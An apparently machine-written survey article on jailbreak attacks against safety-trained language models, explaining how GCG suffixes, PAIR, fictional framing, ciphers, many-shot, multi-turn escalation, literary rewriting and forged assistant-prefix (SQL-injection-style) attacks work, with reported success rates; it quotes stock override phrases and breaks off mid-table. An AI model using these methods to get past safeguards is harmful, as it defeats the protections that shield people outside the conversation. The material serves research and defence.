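# Jailbreak attacks on safety-trained language models and their reported success rates

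## What is a jailbreak, and how does it differ from prompt injection?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Users were already trying this on ChatGPT in its first months. Developers and researchers also write jailbreaks to test safety measures, and they usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets an answer. These rates can be hard to reconcile. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that human testers routinely reach 100% against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

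### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Each token also depends on everything before it, so a reply that starts by agreeing tends to keep agreeing.

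This procedure handles a single sequence, with no separate inputs for each participant. A chat product therefore uses a chat template, a fixed format that joins all the turns into one input. The template puts a role marker before each piece to show whose turn it is. A typical input starts with the system marker and the system prompt, in which the application's developer tells the model its job. In an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), the system prompt makes the model a helpful financial assistant that keeps its answers concise. The user marker and the user's words come next. The input ends with the assistant marker, and the model continues from there. When the user asks a second question, the application sends the whole exchange again with the new turn at the end.

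Many current models have further roles, one for the model's own reasoning and one for the output of tools, such as a fetched web page. Ye and colleagues stress that roles carry different amounts of authority. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and a model should use tool output as information without obeying it. But this ranking exists only in the tags inside the stream and in how the model has been trained to respond to them. NIST traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data sharing a channel. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

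### Safety training and refusals

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of huge amounts of internet text, which gives it no settled habit of refusing anything. Developers then train it further. In the pipeline that NIST describes, people write ideal answers for the model to imitate. People also compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to give answers that the second model scores highly. If the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal, the chat model learns to refuse. A refusal is often a sentence or two long, and the model produces it token by token like any other reply. Training makes refusals likely and harmful answers unlikely, but it does not necessarily remove the model's ability to write harmful answers, which attackers try to elicit.

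Companies often add a second safeguard on top of a model's safety training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs Claude Fable 5 alongside safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. To get a forbidden answer from a product like this, a user has to get past both the classifiers and the model's training. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, which is broad enough to cover both kinds of safeguard.

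### Three attacks, three targets

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to break rules set by its developer. For example, a developer might train its model not to write out copyrighted song lyrics. The model refuses when a user asks for a song's lyrics, but writes them when the user asks for a scene in which a singer rehearses the song from start to finish. When the request is for something more harmful, the people at risk are usually outside the conversation.

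Prompt injection uses untrusted text to override an application's instructions. Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of such attacks, give the example of a translation app. Instead of a sentence to translate, a user enters an instruction to ignore the directions above and output a silly boast. If the app prints the boast, the attacker has gained control over what it does, and the injection has worked even though no safety rule forbids boasting. The attacker need not be the user. In *indirect* prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads on behalf of another person, who is often the one harmed.

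In prompt leaking, or prompt extraction, an attacker tries to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) describes a Twitter bot that would reveal its prompt if a user told it to ignore the text above and state its initial instructions. This harms the application's developer, who may have spent a long time on wording that competitors can now copy. Surveys classify jailbreaking, prompt injection and prompt leaking as "prompt hacking".

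Schulhoff and colleagues also have a neat pair of cases that separates jailbreaking from injection. Take a request for a threat against a president. If a user types it into a book-recommendation app, after an order to ignore previous instructions, that is prompt injection, because the developer's template asked for a book. If the user puts the same request straight to a model with no template around it, they call it jailbreaking. (On a stricter usage the bare request is not yet a jailbreak. It is the thing a jailbreak is supposed to unlock.)

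### Why writers mix them up

Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it for jailbreaking. His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is that "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection". He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself.

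Security organisations have only partly adopted this distinction. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, notes in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) that people use the terms interchangeably, and classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST's earlier edition did much the same, which Willison called a misclassification. NIST's 2025 edition places both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks". Schulhoff (2024) writes in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* that he had long thought of jailbreaking as a subset of injection, until a conversation on X changed his mind.

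People sometimes confuse the two terms through carelessness, but the attacks do overlap. When a chat product has a system prompt, a user's jailbreak is joined to trusted text, so it also meets Willison's condition for prompt injection. Some jailbreaks disguise user text as a system prompt or an earlier reply from the assistant. Ye and colleagues count those as prompt injection, but not other jailbreaks. Even Rababah and colleagues, who set out to distinguish the terms, list bypassing content filters among the uses of prompt injection.

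Blue41, a group at KU Leuven, draws probably the most workable distinction. It treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as one possible way to achieve it. On this view, an attack is a jailbreak if it gets the model to break a rule that its developer trained into it, whatever the method. If the attack overrides only the application's own instructions, it is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak.

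People can still disagree about what the rule forbade, and one such disagreement led to a leading model being taken offline in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, and Anthropic had to disable both for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed they knew of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whose account Willison quotes, described the method. Researchers asked the model to review code with known or planted flaws for security issues, and it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code". It complied, and the researchers used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

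Whether this was a jailbreak depends on whether the two requests are really the same. They lead to much the same information, which favours the government's reading, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris replied that defenders need a coding model to fix bugs, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at this. Anthropic settled on the phrase "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that does not open up a wide range of cyber capabilities. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after about two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* adds that every model in a later comparison, including much smaller ones, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had by then trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless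 programming work.

### The parts of a jailbreak experiment

A study has to define in advance which request is forbidden and which answers count as granting it, both of which the Fable 5 dispute left open. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for this. An experiment begins with a set of base requests, which are harmful requests with no attack applied. The attack is a transformation τ that turns a base request *P* into a new prompt τ(*P*), for instance by adding a suffix or by putting the request into an encoding such as Base64. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Jailbreaking*, show the attack as the sum of a jailbreak prompt and a forbidden query. This description fits attacks that add text around a request better than attacks that reword it.

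The new prompt goes to the target *L*, which is a model together with its settings and system prompt. A study of a commercial product must also specify whether *L* includes the safeguard classifiers. A judge *J* then scores the response as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another language model.

The judge scores the response against the base request, *P*, not against the prompt the target received. Suppose *P* is a request for lock-picking instructions, and the attack rewrites it as a request for a story about a burglar. A story with no usable lock-picking instructions should score 0, even if it fulfills the rewritten prompt.

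The attack success rate, or ASR, is the average of these verdicts over all *n* base requests. In the simplest design, with one prompt and one response for each request:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

If a study uses 50 base requests and the judge marks 30 as successes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 30/50, or 60%. Careful researchers also send the 50 requests without the attack. If the model already answers 5 of them, the baseline is 10%, and the attack can account only for the rise from 10% to 60%.

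Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because the rate counts the goals achieved, not the attacks that worked. Suppose an attacker tries ten different prompts on each of 50 requests, and 40 of the 500 prompts work, getting the model to comply with 30 of the requests. The study can then report an ASR of 60%, although only 8% of the prompts succeeded. Studies differ in how they combine individual attempts into a result for each request, so identical percentages may describe quite different results.

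*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has the same parts on a much larger scale. Its base requests are 7,826 harmful intents in ten categories, and its targets are Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. An attacker model made hundreds of thousands of attempts using four families of automated attack. The testing software scored the responses, and every apparent success was then checked separately.

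### What the attacker can see and change

Attackers also differ in their access to the target model. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone can have this access to an open-weight model because its developer publishes the weights for download. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how changes to a prompt would shift the probability of a chosen reply, and can search systematically for a string of characters that makes the model begin its reply with "Sure".

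Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the responses, as an ordinary customer of a closed model does. An attacker with this access works by trial and error or uses a second model to automate the search. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for access between black-box and white-box. Some interfaces also return token probabilities or let the user adjust the randomness of the output. When Claude Opus 4 came out in 2025, Willison noted that developers using Anthropic's API could write the opening of the model's reply, while people on the Claude.ai website could not.

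Hiding a model's weights does not fully protect it, because some attacks transfer between models. An attacker can develop a string on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore use separate symbols for the model used to build an attack and the target model.

Someone who has a model's weights may not need a jailbreak, because a little further training (fine-tuning) can remove the model's tendency to refuse. NIST lists this as a separate attack because it alters the model rather than the prompt. Blue41 points out that capable open models can already be downloaded with their safety measures removed, and that some companies' fine-tuning services offer an easier way around refusals than clever prompting. If a company keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning, an outside user can only work with the prompt.

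## What are the main families of jailbreak attack?

An attacker who can change only the prompt can reword a harmful request, append a string to it, set it inside a story, translate it or spread it over several turns. Surveys classify these attacks in different ways, but the simplest way is to group them by what the attacker changes.

Most of the well-known attacks date from 2023 and 2024, and their success rates were first measured on models that few people still use. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks more evenly by running 13 of them on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set. Attacks can also be compared on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI that several research groups have attacked in different ways. Ntais (2025) found in *Jailbreak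 Mimicry* that this model complied with only 1.5% of harmful requests sent without an attack.

### Optimised suffixes

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is an automated search that exploits a model's tendency to keep agreeing once it has started. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They leave the harmful request as it is and add a suffix of 20 tokens after it. If the request is for lock-picking instructions, the target opening is a sentence such as "Sure, here is how to pick a lock", and the search looks for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply that way. With $x$ for the whole input, suffix included, and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ for the tokens of the target opening, the search minimises the loss

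$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\,(y_i \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

which falls as the opening becomes more likely. The opening has to repeat the request. Otherwise a suffix could get its "sure" by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke instead.

Because tokens are discrete, the search has to change the suffix by swapping one token for another. At each step, the program uses the model's weights to estimate how much every possible replacement at each of the 20 positions would lower the loss. It shortlists the 256 best at each position, draws 512 of those 5,120 swaps at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the best one. Over 500 steps, this takes 256,000 runs of the model. The resulting suffix is usually gibberish. To find a suffix that works on many requests, the program adds up the losses for several requests, and for several models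 if the suffix is meant to transfer to other models.

All of this requires white-box access. With one suffix tuned on 25 requests, Zou and colleagues got Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to comply with 98% of 100 new requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with 84%. The transfer results got most of the attention. Suffixes tuned on open models worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Those figures count an attack as successful if any of four suffixes works. The best short suffix alone worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5% to GPT-4, and GPT-4 answered 8% of the requests with no suffix.

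Other researchers have reported lower success rates for GCG. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran it with the same number of steps and candidates as Zou and colleagues, and it succeeded on 56% of requests with Vicuna-13B and 2% with Llama-2. Zou and colleagues had reported 99% on the smaller Vicuna and 56% on Llama-2 when they fitted each suffix to a single request. Chao's group used different requests and chose their judge because it rarely mistakes a harmless answer for a success. The suffixes they fitted on Vicuna succeeded only 4% of the time on a later version of GPT-4.

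Plain GCG does worse still on many newer models, even when the attacker has the weights. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports 77% success on a Mistral model but 5% on Llama-3-8B. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) got 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the difference to size, which may be part of it, but the models also differ in age and safety training. Their search was also small, with 100 candidates a step for 200 steps, less than a tenth of the original GCG budget, so the 4% is probably best read as a lower bound.

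A better search can find suffixes that succeed much more often. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote, tested and revised new GCG-style search programs with no human in the loop. The programs searched for suffixes that would make GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safeguard classifier from OpenAI, label harmful messages as safe. On 40 requests about weapons of mass destruction that the agents had not seen, their best program succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. The agents mostly recombined parts of earlier attacks and did far worse without a library of those attacks. So a model that withstands ordinary GCG may still be vulnerable to someone who has its weights and a coding agent.

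Transfer to the leading closed models, however, looks weak. Many papers test it with old material, such as the suffixes tuned on Vicuna that *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) still uses on its closed targets. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used a newer source model, Qwen3-4B. The strings that had worked on it succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models. Jailbreaks might transfer somewhat better, because these were prompt injections against agents, which need a correct tool call and not just a compliant answer to succeed.

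Hofer and colleagues also replaced the gradient with random guesses and did about as well, which suggests that the weights may matter less than the attack's name implies. LLM-Adaptive, from Xu and colleagues' benchmark, likewise tries to make the target begin its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement, but it doesn't need the target's weights. It succeeded on 95% of requests to Qwen3-235B and 99% to DeepSeek-V3, but on 5% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Developers seem to differ widely in how well they have defended their models against this kind of attack.

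### Attacks written by another model

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses a second language model as the attacker. Chao and colleagues give this attacker a harmful goal, instructions on how to manipulate a chatbot, and a record of its earlier attempts. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge marks the exchange as a jailbreak or a failure. After a failure, the attacker receives the target's reply, assesses whether its last prompt was an improvement, and writes another. Each attempt starts a new conversation with the target. The main experiments ran 30 of these loops in parallel, with up to three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request.

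PAIR needs only black-box access, and its prompts are ordinary readable English. The attacker's instructions draw on persuasion through logical appeals, appeals to authority and role-play. In the 2024 revision of the paper, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of requests, Gemini Pro on 73% and GPT-4 on 48%, but Llama-2 on only 4% and Claude 2 on none. Successful attacks took 10 to 56 queries on average, depending on the target. PAIR prompts developed on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's gibberish suffixes developed on the same model.

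PAIR's success rate varies widely among newer models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it reached 80% on Qwen3-235B, 54.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 14% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hofer and colleagues tested TAP, a method derived from PAIR that explores several variants of a prompt at once and drops the unpromising ones. As a prompt injection against GPT-5, TAP worked in under 5% of runs, but over four independent searches, its reusable injections succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks.

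The success of these attacks depends heavily on which model writes them. Of the reusable injections written by GPT-5, 4.7% worked on GPT-5 itself, compared with 0.4% of those written by the smaller GPT-5-mini. Some models with good safety training refused to write injections, and others wrote ones that warned the target not to trust them. A capable model that did neither would be a more serious test, and attackers can train one.

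### Role-play and fictional framing

The oldest jailbreaks need only a chat window. The user tells the model to play a character who has no rules, or asks for a story in which someone explains the forbidden topic. Both methods change the setting of the request but not its content. The best-known persona is DAN, short for "do anything now".

Ready-made versions of these prompts quickly became less effective. Chao and colleagues tested ten of the most popular templates from a website where people shared jailbreaks, and found average success rates of 20% on GPT-3.5, 3% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama-2 and two Claude models. Their selection favored high rates, since they had picked the templates that worked best. Developers can collect public templates and train against them, but this is much harder with a story written afresh for each request.

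Ntais trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to write such stories automatically, using 529 pairs of a harmful request and a fictional reframing that had worked. The reframings present the request as something a screenwriter or game designer needs for a project. On 200 new requests, with one attempt at each, the trained model's reframings drew harmful answers from GPT-OSS-20B 81.0% of the time. The success rate was 45.2% for hand-written attacks from the literature and 12.0% for a model asked to do the reframing without this training.

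This is the same GPT-OSS-20B on which the small GCG search reached 4%. The comparison is rough because the judges and amounts of effort differed, but resistance to one family of attack is evidently a poor guide to resistance to another. Ntais had also checked his training examples against GPT-OSS-20B, so his attacker's training had already involved this target. The same prompts succeeded less often on GPT-4 (66.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (33.0%). Their 79.5% success rate on Llama 3 includes harmful answers that a filter removed after the model wrote them.

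Ntais had people judge whether each answer gave information that someone could act on, and consulted another model in unclear cases. GPT-4 often wrote code that was too minimal to be useful, which is one reason it scored lower on hacking requests.

### Encodings and rare languages

Another approach is to change the form of the request. The attacker encodes it in Base64 or a simple cipher, reverses the text, or translates it into a language that is scarce in the training data. The attack works if the model understands the disguised request well enough to answer it but its safety training does not lead it to refuse. The attacker needs ordinary access and, in most versions, no feedback from the target. These attacks also use few tokens. On one Llama model, Xu and colleagues measured about 1,800 tokens for MultiJail, which translates requests, and 74,000 for PAIR.

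MultiJail, from 2023, is much less effective against newer models. It succeeded on 68.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 in the benchmark, but on 28% of those to Qwen3-235B, 17% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 13% to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Ciphers show nearly the opposite pattern. CipherChat, also from 2023, scored 9.5% on GPT-3.5, 42.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50% on Qwen3-235B. GPT-3.5 may have read the ciphers too poorly to be misled by them, but decoding ability can't explain all the results. CipherChat scored 68% on a small Mistral model from 2023 and 0.5% on OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that should be able to decode a simple cipher. Flip, a 2025 attack that reorders the text of the request, showed a similar split, scoring 73.5% on Qwen3-235B, 26.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and zero on o1-mini.

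(Best-of-N, which scrambles spelling and capital letters at random and keeps trying, looks similar but owes its success mainly to the number of attempts.)

### Many examples of compliance

In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and puts the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer, just as it will label a new film review after seeing a few dozen labelled good or bad. The attacker types the exchanges as plain text in a single message, although forged role markers could make them look more like real turns.

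The attack needs a model that accepts very long inputs, which most models did not before 2023. Researchers at Anthropic described it in 2024 and found that it failed with five examples but worked consistently with 256. None of the 13 attacks in Xu and colleagues' benchmark is of this type, so there is no success rate on newer models to compare with those of other attacks. Its obvious weakness is that a prompt containing hundreds of harmful exchanges gives a safeguard classifier plenty to detect.

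### Gradual escalation

A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages, none of which need look harmful on its own. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a related topic, asks for a bit more detail, then asks the model to expand on something it has just written. When the conversation reaches the forbidden material, the model's own earlier answers are part of the context. The standard example is Crescendo, from 2024. It needs only a normal chat, but the attacker has to read each answer and adapt. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) states that Crescendo's developers reported success rates above 70%.

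Multi-turn attacks have remained more effective on newer models than most other families. ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack that Xu and colleagues tested, succeeded on 70% of requests to GPT-3.5. On newer models, it succeeded on 64.5% for Qwen3-235B, 53% for o1-mini, 35.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 25% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Many attacks in the benchmark have a higher maximum success rate, but few work as evenly across all ten models. Xu's group suggest that safety training relies mainly on short, single-turn examples and so barely covers long conversations.

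Filters are also less effective here. Xu's group added Llama Guard, a widely used safeguard classifier, to a small Mistral model. The classifier blocked more than 99% of the previously successful LLM-Adaptive attacks, but only 21% of ActorBreaker's.

### Changes of tone and literary style

Changing the tone of a harmful request can be enough to jailbreak a model. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote harmful requests in 11 tones, including fearful, curious, polite and threatening, and sent them to 16 models, most of them open models from 2024. The rewriting raised success rates by up to 57 percentage points. On one small Llama model, the rate for HarmBench requests rose from 7% to 64.5%. On Grok 4, one of the newer models, it rose from 14% to 28.5%. Fear, curiosity and compassion worked best, and hostile tones had little effect.

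Those numbers overstate the effect of any single tone. Across all 16 models, no tone scored above 14% on HarmBench, yet the rates for individual models average about 36%. The model rates therefore seem to count a request as broken if any of its 11 versions worked.

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) made much larger changes in the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, published in April 2026. They started with plain harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrote them in five styles borrowed from literature and philosophy:

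- a cyberpunk tale, to be analysed in the way a folklorist would analyse a fairy tale
- a dense administrative document, to be translated into plain terms
- a text with its meaning scattered in fragments, to be reconstructed
- a medieval theological dispute, to be resolved
- a stream-of-consciousness memoir, to be psychoanalysed

Each prompt was a single text message, with no follow-up, and nobody adapted the prompts to particular targets. The benchmark has 7,047 items, and the researchers tested 31 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral.

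The original prompts had an attack success rate of 3.84%. After stylistic rewriting, the overall rate was 55.75%, though the paper also gives 55.14% for the rewritten prompts alone. Theological disputes had the highest success rate, at 64.7%, and memoirs the lowest, at 36.8%. Rates varied more between models than between styles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the rewritten prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.6%, GPT-5.4 to 30.2%, GPT-OSS-20B to 59.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73.2% and Gemini 3 Flash to 81.0%. On requests about weapons of mass destruction, the two Claude models gave no unsafe answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gave them 90.7% of the time.

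Galisai's group conclude that models refuse because they recognise familiar wording, not because they understand what the user wants. A jump from 4% to 55% with the goal held constant is strong evidence that wording matters a great deal, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the jump.

One is the scoring, in which three language models voted on whether each answer was unsafe. Their instructions, as printed in the paper, include the answer but not the original request, and tell the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. That makes little difference for a flat refusal, the usual response to a plain prompt, but it could matter more for a long essay about an imaginary theological quarrel, which leaves more room for doubt. All three judges were also among the 31 models tested.

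The other is that the prompts change more than style. Each one also gives the model an intellectual task designed so that a good solution amounts to the instructions the attacker wanted. The theological version, for instance, asks for the outcome as a modern protocol. Galisai's group acknowledge this and describe the task as a way to set the model's tendency to be helpful against its safety rules. The benchmark therefore measures a combination of techniques, and unfamiliar language is just one of them.

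### Why attackers combine techniques

Attackers have combined methods almost since the first automated attacks. When GCG suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, a member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds per request rewording the human-readable part, and got nearly all of the remaining requests through. To get one harmful answer from Claude 2, the team first had the model play a word game that replaced key terms, then added the suffix.

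Some techniques, such as ciphers and odd writing styles, hide what the request is about. Others, such as fictional frames, supply a reason to answer it, while suffixes and demanding tasks push the model towards starting a response. An attack may fail if it only hides the topic or only supplies a reason to comply.

Combinations are also hard to train against because there are so many of them. A developer can train a model to refuse each of ten known techniques, but those techniques make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, not counting variations in wording. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* bases its attacker on this idea, treating an attack as a combination of skills and intents.

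Shida and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-OSS-20B with three well-known elements: presenting good and bad answers side by side as teaching material, giving the model an expert persona, and asking it to rate its own answer. The side-by-side format alone succeeded in one of seven harm categories (14.3%), and all three elements together succeeded in five (71.4%). With only seven categories, these percentages are imprecise. The format and self-rating also succeeded in five categories without the persona, so adding it had no detectable effect. Shida's group believe that the extra tasks use up reasoning the model would otherwise apply to safety, but they did not measure this. The results fit equally well with the more modest explanation that the model's training had not included this combination.

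Xu and colleagues provide better evidence. Their strongest attack on average was ReNeLLM, which rewords the request and then hides it inside a harmless-looking task such as completing a piece of code. It succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% to o1-mini, the two models with the lowest average attack success rates in the study. It failed every time on Qwen2.5-Max, and its results varied more than any other attack's when the researchers repeated it on the same questions.

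Combining attack suffixes does not always raise the success rate. When Zou and colleagues joined three GCG suffixes into one string, success rose from 47.4% to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but fell from 29.1% to 24.2% on GPT-4. With the combined string, GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the prompt and responded with a request for clarification.

The rates below come from studies with different requests, judges and attempt budgets, so small differences between rows mean little.

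| Family | What the attacker changes | Access needed | Earlier result | Result on models of 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | Adds a computed string after the request | Weights, or a similar open model | Zou and colleagues: 84% on Llama-2 | Tan and colleagues: 4% on GPT-OSS-20B, with a small search |
| Model-written (PAIR) | Rewrites the request after each refusal | Chat or API | Chao and colleagues: 48% on GPT-4, 0% on Claude 2 | Xu and colleagues: 14% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 80% on Qwen3-235B |
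| Role-play and fiction | Puts the request in a persona or story | Chat or API | Chao and colleagues: 3% on GPT-4 with public templates | Ntais: 33% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 81% on GPT-OSS-20B |
| Rare languages | Translates the request | Chat or API | Xu and colleagues: 68.5% on GPT-3.5 | Xu and colleagues: 17% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Ciphers | Encodes the request | Chat or API | Xu and colleagues: 9.5% on GPT-3.5 | Xu and colleagues: 42.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
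| Many-shot | Adds invented examples of compliance | Chat or API with long inputs | Anthropic: 5 examples failed, 256 worked | No comparable rate |
| Multi-turn | Spreads the request over a conversation | Chat or API | Crescendo: above 70% | Xu and colleagues: 35.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (ActorBreaker) |
| Literary style | Rewrites the request as a text to interpret | Chat or API | 3.84% for the plain prompts, on the same 31 models | Galisai and colleagues: 55.75% over 31 models |

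## How does an SQL-injection-style attack work on a chat model?

A GCG suffix pushes a model to begin its reply with agreement. An attacker can do this more directly by writing the agreeing words and passing them off as the start of the model's reply. *SQL Injection Jailbreak* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) uses this method in an attack that needs no search over tokens, called SIJ after SQL injection in databases.

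### Injection in a database

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search by author but leaves out books that are away for repair. When a visitor types Austen, the site pastes the name into a ready-made command:

```sql
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen' AND status = 'on shelf'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the name starts and stops. A more inventive visitor types Austen followed by a quotation mark and two hyphens, and the site pastes that in too:

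```sql
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen' -- ' AND status = 'on shelf'
```

The extra quotation mark ends the name early. The two hyphens start a comment, which is a note for programmers, so the database ignores the rest of the line. That includes the condition about the shelf, so the visitor also gets the titles under repair. Zhao and colleagues start from a more harmful case, in which an attacker changes someone else's password because a comment mark has disabled the rest of the command.

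The usual remedy is a parameterised query. The site sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the slot, so it treats the quotation mark and hyphens as part of an author's name and finds no such author.

### Forging the start of the answer

A chat template pastes pieces together much as the library's site does. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the input is

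$$T_s + T_{up} + T_u + T_{ap}$$

where $T_s$ is the system prompt, $T_{up}$ the user prefix, $T_u$ the user prompt and $T_{ap}$ the assistant prefix. The two prefixes are the role markers for the user and the assistant. The attacker writes only $T_u$. Zhao's group assume that the attacker also knows what the assistant prefix looks like, but has no other knowledge of the model.

An attacker can forge the start of the assistant's reply by ending the user prompt with a copy of the assistant prefix and a few agreeing words. *Virtual Context* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024) added this to four existing attacks and reported that success rose by about 40 percentage points. GCG's success rate rose from 0% to 74% on GPT-4, but the rate for DeepInception, a fixed-template attack, fell from 90% to 67% on GPT-3.5.

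The weak point of this forgery is that the application still adds the real assistant prefix after the user's text. The model therefore reads a request, the start of an answer, and then a signal to start answering. Chat templates have no equivalent of the comment mark that removed the leftover text in the library's command.

SIJ makes do with a rule that explains the leftover marker away. Its user prompt has four parts, in this order:

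- the harmful request, $T_{hi}$
- the pattern control, $T_c$, which tells the model to keep inserting the assistant prefix in its answer, once every so many words, and then supplies a forged copy to mark where the answer supposedly begins
- an agreeing opening, $T_{aap}$, that already obeys the rule, with more copies of the prefix scattered through it
- a trigger, $T_{tri}$, such as the number one at the start of a list

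The full input becomes

$$T_s + T_{up} + \underbrace{T_{hi} + T_c + T_{aap} + T_{tri}}_{T_u} + T_{ap}$$

The real $T_{ap}$ marker usually comes after several copies of it in the middle of text that looks like the model's own answer. If the attack works, the model treats the real marker as another copy, and the most likely next words are the first item on the list.

Stock openings such as "Sure, here is" were too weak, so the researchers had each target model write its own. They showed it ten openings from successful jailbreaks, with the topic left blank, and asked it to write the one it would be most likely to use. If the target still refused, the program changed the spacing of the markers and tried again, for up to seven rounds.

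In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) handle the leftover marker with examples instead of a rule. They split the agreeing opening into single words and put each word in its own forged assistant turn, so that one more assistant turn at the end continues the series. On 440 requests and four open models, this succeeded 62.0% of the time. A forged marker and opening without the extra turns succeeded 29.0% of the time, barely more than the 28.0% for plain requests.

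Zhu's group also retested Virtual Context, which had a 34.7% success rate. In a sample of responses they read, Llama-3.3 usually identified what the prompt contained but treated the agreeing words as part of the user's question. The real marker at the end does seem to undermine a simple forgery, at least on models newer than those Zhou and colleagues attacked.

### Success rates on open and closed models

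Zhao and colleagues tested SIJ on five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using all 520 harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set, and on five closed models, using 50 of those requests. In the rates below, an answer counts as a success if it contains none of the usual refusal phrases, which is a lenient test. For the harm score, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the ratings were averaged over all answers, including refusals.

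| Model | Plain request | SIJ | Harm score with SIJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5% | 98.9% | 4.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 96.5% | 4.58 |
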